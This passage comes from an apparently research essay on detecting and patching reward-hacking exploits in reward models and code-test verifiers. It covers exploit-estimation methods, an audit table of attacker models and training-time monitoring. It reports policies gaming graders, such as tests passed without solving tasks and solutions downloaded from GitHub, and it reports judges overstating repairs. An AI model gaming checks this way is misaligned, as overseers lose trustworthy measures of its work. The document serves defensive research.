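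The developer has to withhold closely related entries together, or the test will measure protection against variants of exploits the reward model was trained on. The five entries on unrequested explanations in Baldo and colleagues' list, for example, would count as one kind. Kinds seen only once may be the best to withhold, because Böhme's work rests on the hypothesis that rare discoveries carry most of the information about what remains undiscovered. But each of these kinds has only one example, so the developer would have to generate more.

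The test's main limitation is that it can withhold only kinds of exploit that somebody has already found. It misses exploits that no search can generate or that no judge recognises as flaws. Because results on fixed examples may not predict what a policy learns, the developer should also train a policy against each reward model. With 25 kinds, she would have to retrain the reward model 25 times and train 25 policies, or do each five times if she withholds five kinds at a time.

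### Bringing in a different searcher

The overlap between two searches gives another estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one search finds 25 kinds of exploit, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found 40% of the first one's list. If it also found 40% of all kinds, there are 50 in total. The two searches together found 35, so both missed 15. This calculation assumes the searches are independent. Two language models from the same family probably miss many of the same exploits, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

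*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tested its repaired verifiers on stronger agents that had not been used in the repairs. According to Rajan, the repairs cut Claude Opus 5's success rate on a set of terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. A developer who relied only on a weaker agent's search for exploits might have concluded that none remained.

A searcher that works differently can be more informative than a stronger one. Rajan tested graders for scientific tasks by having an agent attack them for up to an hour each, and the agent found no exploit in any of the 61 tasks it finished. A simple program then corrupted the reference outputs in known ways, such as scaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders tested this way accepted clearly wrong outputs. The agent had finished attacking four of those five without success. The program corrupted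 correct outputs in the same way that a perturbation family corrupts good responses, so designers who have run out of exploits to train on can still use their rules for testing. The program can't discover new shortcuts, so it complements the agent but doesn't replace it.

Once the developer trains on what the second searcher finds, that searcher's next failure to find an exploit is weaker evidence that few serious ones remain. She needs to keep at least one searcher out of the patching process.

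### Training past the planned length

The most direct test of whether quality stays stable is to train a policy for longer than planned while tracking a gold score. If the gold score hasn't fallen at two or three times the planned length, the developer has some margin. The test needs no list of exploits, because optimisation pushes the policy to find them, as it would in the planned run.

A single run can still be misleading. With the ordinary judge that Li, Wu and Liu tested on MATH, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, so a developer who tried only one would have had a 50% chance of seeing no collapse. Even after ten runs without a collapse, the true collapse rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

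An average gold score can also miss exploits that are rare but serious. If 1% of counselling replies lose 2 points on MindEval, the average falls by only 0.02. The developer should also read the responses on which the reward and the gold score disagree most. This check fails when both scores are wrong in the same way. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, a model exploited a poor choice of test cases three times and passed both the visible and held-out tests.

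### What the code environment audit measured

Programming tasks allow a stricter audit than counselling or fiction, because a program can run a suspected exploit next to a reference solution. Rajan gave the attacking model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked for up to three patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan counted a passing patch as an exploit only if it also behaved differently from the reference fix. Another model wrote a script to compare the patch and the fix on 6 to 12 inputs.

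The table gives the percentage of the 49 tasks that were exploitable. The last column counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, which are less likely to be harmless.

| Attacker | Any difference | Difference on a described input |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0 | 10.2 |

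The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. When it could see part of the fix, it exploited 28 or 29 tasks in each run and 35 different tasks across all three. A policy wouldn't see the fix during training, so the last row is the most realistic in that respect. But training gives a policy far more than three attempts, and it learns from the ones that succeed.

Claims from the models themselves were much less reliable than the executed results:

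- **Attacks.** When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix.
- **Repairs.** A model wrote new tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. In training, such a test would penalise correct work.
- **Verdicts.** When a judge ruled that a new test blocked an exploit, it was right in 31 of the 61 cases that execution could decide. It reported 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

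Discarding tests that reject the reference fix raised the judge's precision only to 62%, because many of the remaining tests also accepted the exploit. The process worked better when execution decided every step. In a coding agent's training data, Rajan identified 324 wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted and produced verified tests for 290 of them. Models alone judged these solutions wrong, and each new test is known to reject only the patch it targets.

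An exploitable task doesn't necessarily produce many exploits. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, a one-shot attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 passing ones from leading models. Both counts, 9 and 12, are lower bounds. The models on the leaderboard hadn't been trained against these tests, so the share of passing solutions that are wrong could grow if someone used the tasks for reinforcement learning.

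The 49 sampled tasks come from two software projects, and other projects may have better or worse tests. Reward models present a larger obstacle, because a counselling reply has no reference solution to run. So a developer would need people to confirm the exploits and check the patches, or she would have to rely on a judge whose accuracy she hasn't established.

### Patching before training or watching during it

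Searching for exploits before training keeps them from being rewarded, but some of the effort goes into exploits that the policy would never find. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) ran over 40,000 attempts on 1,860 terminal tasks in its first stage, and a second, more intensive search led to 331 tasks confirmed as exploitable. Checking can be cheap when execution can show whether an exploit works, and Rajan spent only $14.36 on model calls for the main checks. Repairs take more work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of 731 tasks, and Rajan's one-shot attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks afterwards.

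Monitoring training helps developers focus on exploits that the policy actually uses. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited their 147 environments before training groups of cooperating agents, then again every one to three days during the run. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They looked for suspicious commands and for clusters of identical scores, which often mean that a constant answer earns reward. They also reconstructed the three best sessions in each environment. They made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

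Some of those fixes only replaced one exploit with another. After the team removed later versions of the code from one set of programming tasks, an audit found that the policy had downloaded the code or the solution from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others. An audit before training could have confirmed that the later versions were gone without revealing how the policy would respond.

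Monitoring finds an exploit only after the policy has earned reward for it. Zarov and colleagues cite research by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reward hacking learned in programming environments led to broader misbehaviour, including sabotage. Removing the reward later may not undo such effects. Detectors also have to recognise the exploit, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) warns that its detection rules may miss new strategies.

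The balance between searching for exploits beforehand and watching for them as they spread depends on how easily a developer can notice an exploit and reverse its effects. A habit such as opening replies with "Okay" is hard to predict, easy to count and fairly harmless while it spreads, so watching works well for it. An exploit that leads the policy to give patients dangerous advice justifies searching beforehand, even if the search takes a lot of work and the policy may never find the exploit. Wolf and colleagues found that fixing the reward may not repair the policy, so a developer who relies on watching should also save checkpoints from before each exploit spread.
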